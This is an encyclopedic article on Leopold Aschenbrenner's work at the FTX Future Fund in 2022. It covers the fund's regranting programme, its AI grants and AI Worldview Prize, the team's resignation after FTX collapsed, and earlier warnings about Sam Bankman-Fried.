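# Leopold Aschenbrenner at the FTX Future Fund, and the fund's collapse

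## The Future Fund and Aschenbrenner's role in it

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born investor and former OpenAI researcher. He became widely known in June 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon artificial intelligence might surpass humans, and then launched a hedge fund of the same name. In 2022, before joining OpenAI, he worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund opened to the public that February and ended in November, when FTX collapsed.

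Aschenbrenner's months at the Future Fund come up when people argue about his record. When his hedge fund shrank from $45 billion to around $10 billion in July 2026, critics cited his early work for Bankman-Fried and his lack of experience in managing money, Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. Those months are also relevant to why he has since worked largely outside the institutions of the effective altruism movement, even though he came up through it.

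### Effective altruism and the money behind the fund

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. A group of young Oxford philosophers formally launched it in 2011, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), an article on Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. EA institutions are the funders, charities, research groups and forums that effective altruists founded or mainly run. Many people in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction would be very valuable. Longtermist donors therefore tend to fund work on engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

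The fund's money can be traced to another of the movement's ideas, earning to give, which means taking the best-paid work available in order to donate the proceeds. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers, made the case for it to Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at MIT, who accepted it at once. Bankman-Fried became a Wall Street trader, left in 2017 to trade cryptocurrency through his own firm, Alameda Research, and later founded FTX. He gave mainly through the FTX Foundation, which included the Future Fund. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. All four donors worked in the same group of companies, so the fund in effect had a single source of income.

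### From Columbia to the fund

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at 19. While still a student, he co-founded the university's effective altruism chapter and interned at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, writes that the movement's network eventually led him to the Future Fund. Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues (2026), in *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving*, describe him as an early convert to the movement's principles.

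His best-known research from those years is a paper on existential risk and economic growth, which he developed in part with the economist Philip Trammell. The paper argues that new technology makes humanity richer but also endangers it, and that richer societies choose to spend a larger share of their resources on safety. Faster growth may therefore raise the danger for a while but lower the overall chance that humanity destroys itself, because it brings the richer, safer period sooner. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a June 2024 interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that the paper is a hundred pages of mathematics but its takeaway can be explained in thirty seconds.

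The economist Tyler Cowen, whose grant programme Emergent Ventures had supported Aschenbrenner at 17, advised him against graduate school. After Columbia, he did economics research for a while "at Oxford and other places", then joined the Future Fund.

### The launch

On 28 February 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues introduced the fund in *Announcing the Future Fund*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion board. They planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle manage up to $1 billion. Their stated interests included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. They were especially keen on projects that might one day productively spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

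The team had four members: Nick Beckstead, who was chief executive, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and the philosopher Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined by June. Beckstead came from Open Philanthropy, a much larger EA funder, and he told one questioner that the new fund's work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and its worldview very similar. The two differed mostly in method. The team's primary goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests" of ways to give money away on a large scale. They would continue or expand any model that worked, and if a bold attempt failed, they hoped to come away convinced that they should try something entirely different.

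The team had four funding models in mind. On launch day, it started regranting and opened a three-week call for applications. It planned to offer large prizes later in the year and was also thinking of recruiting founders for projects it wanted to see. It hired no field specialists because it first wanted to find out how many good ideas each field would yield.

One forum user was surprised to find economic growth on the list, since effective altruists concerned with the far future had generally preferred to work on specific dangers. Beckstead replied that the team had a "more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology, but also thought growth was good from a longtermist point of view. Aschenbrenner's paper covers a similar topic, but it is unknown whether he put economic growth on the list.

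### How regranting worked

A foundation's own staff normally find and judge projects. Under regranting, the foundation gives outside people a budget from which they recommend grants, and it then screens and pays those grants. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) explained that they were trying this because large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, and people with other contacts might.

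They began by inviting 21 people. Anyone else could ask to join by recommending a grant and filling in a short form. The two authors preferred people without easy access to funds, and warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would receive no budget. In its first public update, in June 2022, the FTX Future Fund reported that in early April it had expanded the programme to more than a hundred regrantors and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more of them towards the lower end.

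A regrantor had to come up with the idea, handle all communication with the grantee and answer for the quality of the work. The team then reviewed the recommendation. It largely deferred to the regrantor on the merits and looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the surrounding community. The grant also had to fit the foundation's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. Grants to organisations that EA funders already routinely supported were less likely to be approved, because the team mainly wanted to fund new things. The team usually gave its approval within 72 hours, and the fund then handled the payment.

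In one case, a regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach still had an open offer from a law firm, but he took the grant because the team approved it within 24 hours.

Regrantors could give money to people they knew, but they had to disclose any conflict of interest, and the team might then refuse the grant. Aschenbrenner, who answered questions on the forum as "leopold", wrote that a diverse network was part of what made a regrantor effective. He also wrote that the fund had no plans to publish the list of regrantors. Forum users argued about this secrecy in June. Some thought a public list would bring regrantors a flood of requests and flattery, and would let applicants tailor proposals to one person's known tastes. One defender of secrecy conceded that it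 carried risks, including nepotism and weak accountability, and pointed out that the open call, which had balanced them, was now closed.

The fund paid regrantors for both the volume and the quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects a regrantor had seeded. The team also added to the budgets of regrantors whose grants it liked.

Alongside the regrantors, the team created a group of more than fifty "grant recommenders", who had a streamlined form and some deference from the staff but no budget of their own. The team decided partly by lot who took part in which programme. Random assignment allows a fair comparison, because the two groups should not then differ systematically in talent or connections. The team found that it also helped to prevent quarrels over who had received what. One forum user urged the team to use the lottery to compare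 what the grants had achieved after a few years. The June update does not compare the two groups. The lottery could not have shown whether regranting works better than an open call, because the team did not randomise between those two.

### The verdict of June 2022

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, which was already more than its minimum for the year.

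| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | The team's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | The model it was "most excited about" |
| Open call | 69, from over 1,700 applications | about $26 million | "Fine", but slow and less exciting |
| Grants found by staff | 25 | about $73 million | Much as expected, and hard to scale up |

The team believed it would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, and it thought them about as good as its other grants. They had also taken less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The open call had taken about twice as long as the team hoped, and it had failed at one of its main purposes, which was to attract new projects from founders in neighbouring communities, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk. Most of the interesting applications came from effective altruists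 or people who already worked on the fund's topics.

The comparison between regranting and the open call is weaker than it looks. The staff-time figure leaves out the hours regrantors put in, although regranting was designed to shift work from staff to them. The open call may not have had a fair trial either. One forum user pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone outside the movement with a full-time job to work out a fundable idea. The sample of regrants was also lopsided, since more than half of the regrantors had made no grants and eleven large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. The team said it was too early to be sure of several findings and planned a systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX failed in November.

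After the Future Fund collapsed, the funding platform Manifund started a regranting programme of about $2 million and credited the fund with pioneering the model. Despite the talk of decentralised giving, more than half of the Future Fund's money up to June had gone to projects that its staff had found.

### What Aschenbrenner himself did

The best evidence of Aschenbrenner's individual role is the regranting announcement, which lists his name before his chief executive's. He also wrote the fund's replies to questions beneath it, whereas Beckstead answered most of the questions beneath the launch post. This suggests that regranting was Aschenbrenner's particular responsibility, or at least that he represented it publicly, but it does not show that he invented the scheme or made the final decisions about it.

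It is much less clear which grants he handled. The June update sorts the grants by channel, subject and size, but does not attribute them to individual staff. The omission matters most for the 25 grants that staff found themselves, because someone on a very small team picked those projects. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had objected to some biosecurity grants that Bankman-Fried liked, so he evidently had a say in decisions outside regranting.

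The other source is his own account to Patel, about a year and a half after the collapse. He called the fund "a startup foundation" and said that the team had expected to give away billions of dollars and rethink philanthropy from first principles. He said he worked 70 hours a week for almost a year. He is the only source for the hours. The fund collapsed only about nine months after its launch, so either he rounded up or he began before it went public. He also recalled academics writing to thank the team for such a quick and straightforward process. That fits the 72-hour approvals, and the fund did decide on a large majority of open-call applications within roughly two weeks. But about an eighth took longer, and one applicant was still asking for a result in June.

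Some accounts of this period contain errors. Patel said Aschenbrenner was 18 when he helped run the fund, but he graduated at 19 in 2021, so he must have been 19 or 20 when it launched. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* says he left before FTX imploded. By his own account, he was still at the fund when FTX collapsed, and he lost his job "from one day to the next".

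### Berkeley or the Bahamas

Son also repeats a line from critics that Aschenbrenner helped Bankman-Fried "run a charity out of a Bahamas penthouse". Aschenbrenner told Patel that the team was based in the San Francisco Bay Area and was separate from the business. He had good reason by then to stress his distance from FTX, but in March 2022, before the scandal, Beckstead gave a university applicant who asked for the foundation's postal address one on Center Street in Berkeley. This supports what Aschenbrenner said about the location, though a postal address does not prove where the team worked.

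*Behind the scenes of how ‘effective altruism’ went to die* (Chow, 2024) describes the penthouse as Bankman-Fried's home, which he shared with colleagues, a 12-minute ride from the FTX offices. The Chronicle of Philanthropy retells a scene from Lewis's book in which Bankman-Fried's top lieutenants spent two nights of 2022 in a penthouse near the company's headquarters, setting priorities for $300 million of giving that year and as much as $1 billion the next. The article names no one from the Future Fund among them, but the fund's grantmakers might well have attended a meeting on that subject. In June they had thanked "other folks at FTX" for their help, so the fund was not completely separate from the company. Visits to the Bahamas are therefore quite possible, but the evidence suggests that the team was based in Berkeley, and the critics seem to confuse the donor's home with the fund's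 office.

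## The fund's AI grants and its AI Worldview Prize

The Future Fund's team called artificial intelligence the development most likely to change humanity's course this century, but the fund spent more on other things in its first months. In September 2022, it offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could show that its beliefs about AI were badly wrong.

### Where the AI money went

In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund reported 262 grants and investments, 76 of them for AI. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but 15% of the money, about $20 million out of $132 million. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with roughly $500,000 for the fund as a whole. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and effective altruism received $34 million, each through fewer grants than AI.

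The fund's outside regrantors chose 60 of the 76.

| Channel | AI grants | Money for AI | AI's share of the channel's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 60 | about $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 15 | about $5 million | 19% |
| Grants found by staff | 1 | about $5 million | 7% |

Outsiders put about a third of their money into AI, while the staff made a single AI grant. The June update does not explain the gap. One plausible reason is that AI safety was a young field, with many people who needed a salary or stipend but few organisations that could use grants of millions of dollars. The AI label may also miss some relevant spending, such as the staff's $2 million grant to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

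Most of the AI grants therefore went through the programme that Aschenbrenner presented in public. The regrantors chose the projects, so the grants are weak evidence of his own taste in AI projects.

The largest AI grant described in the update was $5 million for Ought, a research organisation that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund hoped this work would help people supervise more capable AI. Ought favoured "process-based" systems, in which people check the steps that lead to an answer instead of judging only the answer, which may be too hard to assess.

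Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million through the open call. The grant was for him, his students and his collaborators to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The team singled out his application as one it might not otherwise have considered, and had hoped for more such applications outside biosecurity.

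Other grants paid for training, forecasting, prizes and student projects. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and technical safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey of AI experts on when machines would outperform humans, and to publish the results. Another $50,000 funded prizes for detecting neural networks that suddenly change their behaviour under hidden conditions. More than twenty university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mainly in AI safety.

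Ought and the one staff-found grant account for about half of the AI money. The other 74 grants averaged only about $135,000.

By September 2022 the fund had committed more than $160 million, so the June breakdown covers roughly four fifths of the total. These figures exclude the stake of about $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies bought in Anthropic, an AI developer, as a business investment. That stake was about 25 times as large as all the AI grants the fund had reported by June.

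### What the prize was meant to do

The AI Worldview Prize opened on 23 September 2022, with a deadline three months later. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons for it. They thought others had not scrutinised the assumptions behind their AI spending enough, and they wanted outsiders to test them. They considered it "really possible" that the whole concern with AI was a misguided sideshow, that they should concentrate on it even more, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. They also wanted to find out whether large prizes, the third funding model in their plan for the year, were a good way to give money away.

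Listings differ on whether Aschenbrenner, the "leopold" of that byline, was an author of the announcement. The EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), an index of posts about the contest, shows only Beckstead, while a copy of the announcement names Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill, Ramakrishnan and Balwit. The longer byline is almost certainly right. The index evidently shows only the first author, since it gives one name for a later announcement that had two, and the prize post also appears on Balwit's forum page.

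The rules defined AGI by its economic effect. Entrants were to imagine a world where a computer program could do any job a human can do, including a manager's, for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed once AI systems caused a transformation as profound as the one that would follow in that world, even if they did not replace every worker.

The contest concerned three probabilities. The first was misalignment risk, the chance that humanity dies out or drastically reduces its future potential because it loses control of AGI, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. The others were the chances that someone would develop AGI by each of two dates.

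| Question | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) | not offered |

Misalignment risk covered more than extinction. The forecaster Eli Lifland asked whether it included a future that is great by today's standards but has 1% or less of the value humanity could have achieved, and Beckstead replied that this would count. A bad future would not count if the AI faithfully served someone whose values were mistaken.

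The team also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its position. It promised at least $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of the next three, a guaranteed minimum of $195,000.

To check the fund's own verdicts, Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, was to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, to review some of the most popular or nominated entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entry one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000. In its announcement, the fund conceded that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, and described them as a lay jury. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that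 superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had.

### Whose probabilities, and how hard they were to move

According to a footnote in the announcement, the probabilities were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the team or its donors, so they cannot be read as Aschenbrenner's forecast, even though he co-signed the post. A better clue to his thinking at the time is his review, written for Open Philanthropy, of a report by its researcher Tom Davidson on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. The forum user nostalgebraist says Aschenbrenner found little in the report to disagree with. That suggests he took very rapid growth seriously, but it doesn't show when he expected AGI. His well-known forecast of AGI around 2027 came two years later.

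Beckstead stated each figure as a subjective probability, meaning the betting odds he would consider fair. He based his estimate of misalignment risk mainly on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, though he thought Carlsmith's final estimate was perhaps somewhat low. He combined several rough models to estimate when AGI would arrive. One was Davidson's statistical starting point, which gave an 8% chance by 2036 before any detailed look at the technology. Beckstead also expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for decades, but was extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need. He was impressed enough by progress in deep learning that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, though no argument for such an early date had changed his estimate much.

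He pictured the yearly chance of AGI falling steadily from the early 2020s to about half its starting level by 2100. This fits the published figures, since a yearly chance that falls from about 1 percentage point to half a point adds up to 60% by 2100 and just under 20% by 2043.

Odds show more clearly how much persuasion a prize required. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Since 45% equals odds of about 0.82, a winner needed evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI comes by 2043 as if it does not. Reaching 75%, or odds of 3, required evidence 12 times as likely.

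Sceptics had a somewhat easier task on this measure. Lowering the 2043 figure to 10% required a change by a factor of only 2.25, and lowering it to 3% required a factor of about 8. The thresholds for misalignment risk also favoured sceptics somewhat.

Forecasts are still far apart in late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. That milestone is narrower than the prize's AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, if it comes at all.

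### Objections and replies

Beckstead invited criticism beneath the post. He asked readers to suppose that the contest had failed to change the fund's views and to say what would have made it succeed.

Many of the answers concerned the judges. Guy Raveh found it strange to spend so much on changing one person's views when the money could reward work that persuades many people. David Thorstad wanted judges who were less worried about AI than the typical effective altruist. The fund had already explained in its announcement that it was judging the contest because its own probability estimates determined its grants, and that it did not expect others to treat its verdicts as authoritative. That is a good reason to aim the contest at the fund, but it doesn't ensure that the fund can be persuaded. The fund acknowledged in the same announcement that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent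 tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake.

Nostalgebraist supported this point by noting that Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of the reports Beckstead relied on, and that several were unfavourable. One economist, Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". Nostalgebraist argued that experts would be more likely to enter if they knew why such reviews had changed so little. Davidson answered that he had published a response to each review and that the reviewers were more positive than the quotations implied. He was right that some reviewers objected to false precision without saying whether his estimate was too high or too low. But he agreed that two of the economists, who are the kind of experts the prize was meant to attract, thought explosive growth far less likely than he did.

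Another user, Habryka, thought misalignment risk was high but did not know which of Beckstead's beliefs to argue against, since the two had probably read most of the same arguments. An argument that Beckstead had already taken into account would not change his odds. Beckstead suggested that entrants explain which of the probabilities in Carlsmith's report were wrong.

The team defended the size of the prizes by arguing that wrong beliefs about AI could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and that big prizes would show whether experts who dismissed the subject could refute it once they had a reason to try. Jay Bailey warned that so much money could bias entrants' own beliefs towards whatever would win. Another user, Emrik, feared that the money would draw people into forecasting who would otherwise have worked on making AI safe.

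Nuño Sempere objected to paying only for large shifts, because entrants would have a reason to hide evidence against their own side, and because it might be hard to fairly reward two essays that together crossed a threshold. He preferred payment in proportion to the information each entrant provided. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth disproportionately little to a funder. Suppose a funder splits its money equally between two scenarios and then becomes one percentage point more confident in one of them. It moves about 1% of its budget, and that money does about 1% more good. A ten-point shift moves about 10% of the budget, and that money does about 10% more good, so the total benefit is about a hundred times larger. This justifies much larger rewards for large shifts but, as Sempere pointed out, does not remove the incentive to argue one side.

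Michael Dickens noticed that although the team had said it might be working on the wrong parts of the AI problem, an essay that proved this would not change any of the three probabilities. Beckstead answered that the contest was an experiment and that the team had begun with something it could judge fairly cleanly. Such an essay might still have won $50,000 for informing the fund's overall perspective, but it could not have won the large prizes. Another commenter, Linch, thought three months was too short for anyone who did not already have a counterargument in mind. Critics had made a similar complaint about the fund's three-week open call.

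### The unfinished contest and its successor

The contest attracted serious work on both sides. The most prominent posts on LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page include Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI catastrophe and the user porby's essay arguing that strong general AI is coming soon. Each drew more than a hundred comments. But the fund's team resigned in November, about seven weeks into the contest, so the fund learned little about its AI beliefs or about prizes. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

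That same month, Open Philanthropy (2022) promised its own contest so that entrants' work would not go to waste, but with different judges and less money. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, not much more than the Future Fund's guaranteed minimum. They kept the questions about misalignment risk and AGI by 2043, and accepted anything first published since the day the Future Fund announced its prize.

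They also dropped the thresholds. The judges gave two thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one third to how well it clarified the concepts. They were a panel of anonymous employees, so that entrants could not write for one person's opinions. The panel's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Colleagues at one EA funder therefore already disagreed by as much as the Future Fund had hoped an outstanding essay might move Beckstead.

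Thorstad again asked for outside judges. Schukraft replied that he shared the worry about groupthink. He said that Open Philanthropy had considered using outside judges, but that they could not easily represent the views it wanted to test.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing that financial markets were not pricing in AGI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing an argument, based on human evolution, that AI would suddenly depart from its makers' intentions. At least one entry to the Future Fund's competition also won a prize in this contest. Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, posted in October 2022, took a third prize of $25,000.

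When asked how much the winners had changed Open Philanthropy's mind, Schukraft said he would not interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had looked for the best challenges to their views, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. This suggests that the Future Fund's prize would also have changed little. The evidence is weak, though, because the largest award in the new contest was one thirtieth of what the Future Fund had offered.

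## The collapse of FTX and the team's resignation

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, eight days after the first serious public doubts about FTX's finances and one day before the company filed for bankruptcy. Some grantees lost money the fund had promised them, and others faced having to return what they had already received. People in the effective altruism movement also began to ask what the team had known about Bankman-Fried.

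### From the first doubts to bankruptcy

On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk published details from the balance sheet of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Reynolds explained in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) that Alameda held too much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX had created. The price of FTT depended on confidence in FTX, so any trouble at the exchange would also shrink Alameda's assets.

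On 6 November, the head of Binance, a larger exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to take their money out of FTX, which halted withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy FTX but backed out the next. The Future Fund's team resigned on the 10th. On the 11th, FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive.

A rush of withdrawals can ruin a sound bank, because banks lend out most of their deposits, but it should not ruin an exchange, which is supposed to keep its customers' assets. William MacAskill made this point in Greenberg's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), a podcast interview, and added that Bankman-Fried had assured customers that FTX did not operate like a bank. When FTX could not pay its customers, it seemed very likely that someone had misused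 the money and lied about it.

Bankman-Fried had transferred billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda and falsified records to hide the transfers. He spent the money on property, political donations and investments, according to the appeals court ruling that Neumeister described in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). Goldman writes that the Future Fund's grants also came partly from looted accounts. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

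All four of the Future Fund's main donors were convicted over the collapse. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh pleaded guilty, and a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. In 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried appealed his conviction, arguing that the judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. It held that he defrauded customers the moment he moved their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely meant to return it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). He applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September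 he asked the US Supreme Court to review both the conviction and the forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

### The resignation letter

Nick Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill signed the letter and posted it on the EA Forum. They said they were resigning because they could no longer do their work or process grants, and because they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the fund.

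They condemned the conduct of FTX's leaders in the strongest possible terms, but only "to the extent that" those leaders had engaged in deception or dishonesty. They explained that they did not have a full picture and were following the news online. The caution was reasonable on 10 November, when FTX had not yet filed for bankruptcy and prosecutors had charged no one. The team also underestimated the damage. Their letter offered sympathy to "thousands" of customers, but MacAskill later said that more than a million could not get their money out.

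In the rest of the letter, the team told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, and apologised. The signatories no longer worked for the fund, but they gave an email address and promised to answer questions as best they could in a personal capacity.

The team resigned because of FTX's collapse, two days after FTX stopped paying its customers and a day before it filed for bankruptcy. Aschenbrenner's signature on the resignation confirms that he left with them, so The Decoder was wrong to say he left before the collapse.

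### What happened to the grantees

The team did not say how much money remained unpaid, but the unpaid commitments included the AI Worldview Prize. The collapse probably hurt AI safety out of proportion to its share of the money, because many of the AI grants were small and supported individuals. Someone who has turned down other work for a promised stipend usually has less to fall back on than an established organisation.

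Grantees who had already received their money instead faced possible clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers earlier payments. US law allows an estate to recover certain payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The Future Fund had opened only nine months earlier, so all of its grants fell within that period. A recipient can defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith and gave something of comparable value in return, which charities seldom give their donors.

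Someone at Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the fund's grantees, discussed this dilemma in a comment on the letter. The commenter was seriously considering giving back much of the money, but wanted to find a way to help the people who had lost their savings rather than return it to FTX, which might still be in dishonest hands. The commenter also thought clawbacks were unlikely.

The estate pursued charities. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several EA institutions, including the careers charity 80,000 Hours, announced in December 2023 that it had settled for about $26.8 million. That equalled everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022, and exceeded the total of all AI grants the Future Fund had reported by June 2022. In October 2023, the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to investigate $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research charity,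 had received between May and September 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, announced soon after the collapse, before any demand, that it would return its $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money, and Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered bridge grants of less than $10,000 each. This emergency help could not make up for the loss of so large a donor. Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its standards, so even AI safety groups that had never taken money from FTX faced more competition for grants.

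### What the team had heard about Bankman-Fried

The argument about warnings started almost at once. It concerned Alameda's first months, when the firm employed many effective altruists. In the spring of 2018, a large part of the staff left together after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. (MacAskill dates the dispute to 2017, but a former employee who left in the split gives April 2018.)

Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among those employees, wrote on Twitter that people in the movement had known of Bankman-Fried's misconduct at the time. Beneath the resignation letter, he wrote more carefully that Alameda's staff had complained of reckless risks, large losses and a failure to separate investors' money from the firm's own. He also said that Bankman-Fried had registered the company in his name alone, contrary to an agreement with his co-founders, and had then used his legal ownership to deprive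 them of their stakes. Vaughan believed that this account had circulated widely among the movement's leaders and that some members of the Future Fund's team knew it, but he did not allege that anyone at the fund knew of fraud at FTX.

Former employees replied and disagreed with each other. One, posting anonymously, called Vaughan's summary inaccurate, especially on the ownership dispute. This person accepted that staff had been unhappy about risk, but thought anyone who had heard Bankman-Fried on a podcast could tell he had an enormous appetite for it.

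Another, who posts as nbouscal, was one of Vaughan's sources. He thought the ownership claim "overstated but not fundamentally inaccurate". As he understood it, senior staff had offered to buy Bankman-Fried out, but Bankman-Fried refused and bought them out instead, with an unfair advantage because he was the sole owner. Nbouscal also rejected the idea that the quarrel was mainly about risk. He blamed Bankman-Fried's "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards" and his belief that rules did not apply to him.

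Nbouscal gave examples from memory and warned that he might have details wrong. Alameda had made perhaps $10 million to $30 million by exploiting a gap between bitcoin prices in Japan and elsewhere. It then lost nearly all of that through bad trades and carelessness, which included failing to notice that transfers worth millions had never arrived. These examples support Vaughan's point about weak financial controls. Nbouscal acknowledged that he had clashed with Bankman-Fried perhaps more than anyone else at the firm, and that readers should discount his opinion accordingly.

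Vaughan was wrong, or at least badly overstated his case, when he wrote that so few people had spoken up because most of those who left had signed non-disclosure agreements in return for severance pay. Two former employees replied that their agreements did not stop them from criticising the company, and one of them had helped negotiate the terms. Nbouscal then checked old messages and concluded that the clause had probably been dropped during the negotiations.

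It is harder to establish how far the details had spread. Nbouscal had heard that people spoke to leaders of the movement, but he was not present. One commenter had asked some of those leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and learned only that the split had been hard and that the people who left felt cheated. Vaughan found this credible and conceded that fewer people had known the details than he had thought, but he remained confident that Beckstead and MacAskill had known about the broken agreement and other problems.

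The Lightcone commenter had heard much more. Almost all the movement leaders this person spoke to had advised assuming that Bankman-Fried lied substantially more than most people, though none of them expected large-scale fraud. They also seemed afraid that he would retaliate if he learned who had criticised him, and they asked for confidentiality, which helps explain how a warning could be common in one part of the movement and barely known in another. The commenter thought that taking FTX's money had made grantees, including Lightcone, more reluctant to criticise him in public.

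MacAskill settled part of the dispute in a 2024 interview, when he told Greenberg that he had mostly been in touch with the people who left Alameda. He said they had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. At least one member of the team had therefore heard serious complaints years before the fund existed. MacAskill did not mention a broken ownership agreement or mixed-up funds, the parts of Vaughan's account that came closest to foreshadowing the fraud.

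He also explained why the complaints had stopped worrying him. By 2021 FTX was worth tens of billions of dollars and leading investment firms had backed it. Some of the people who had left Alameda were trading on the exchange, and one kept most of his life savings there. An investor who had been deeply involved in the dispute wrote to congratulate Beckstead on his new job at the foundation. MacAskill's contacts had decided that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. All this was weak evidence of Bankman-Fried's honesty, since a fraudulent company can also look successful, but it would have reassured most people.

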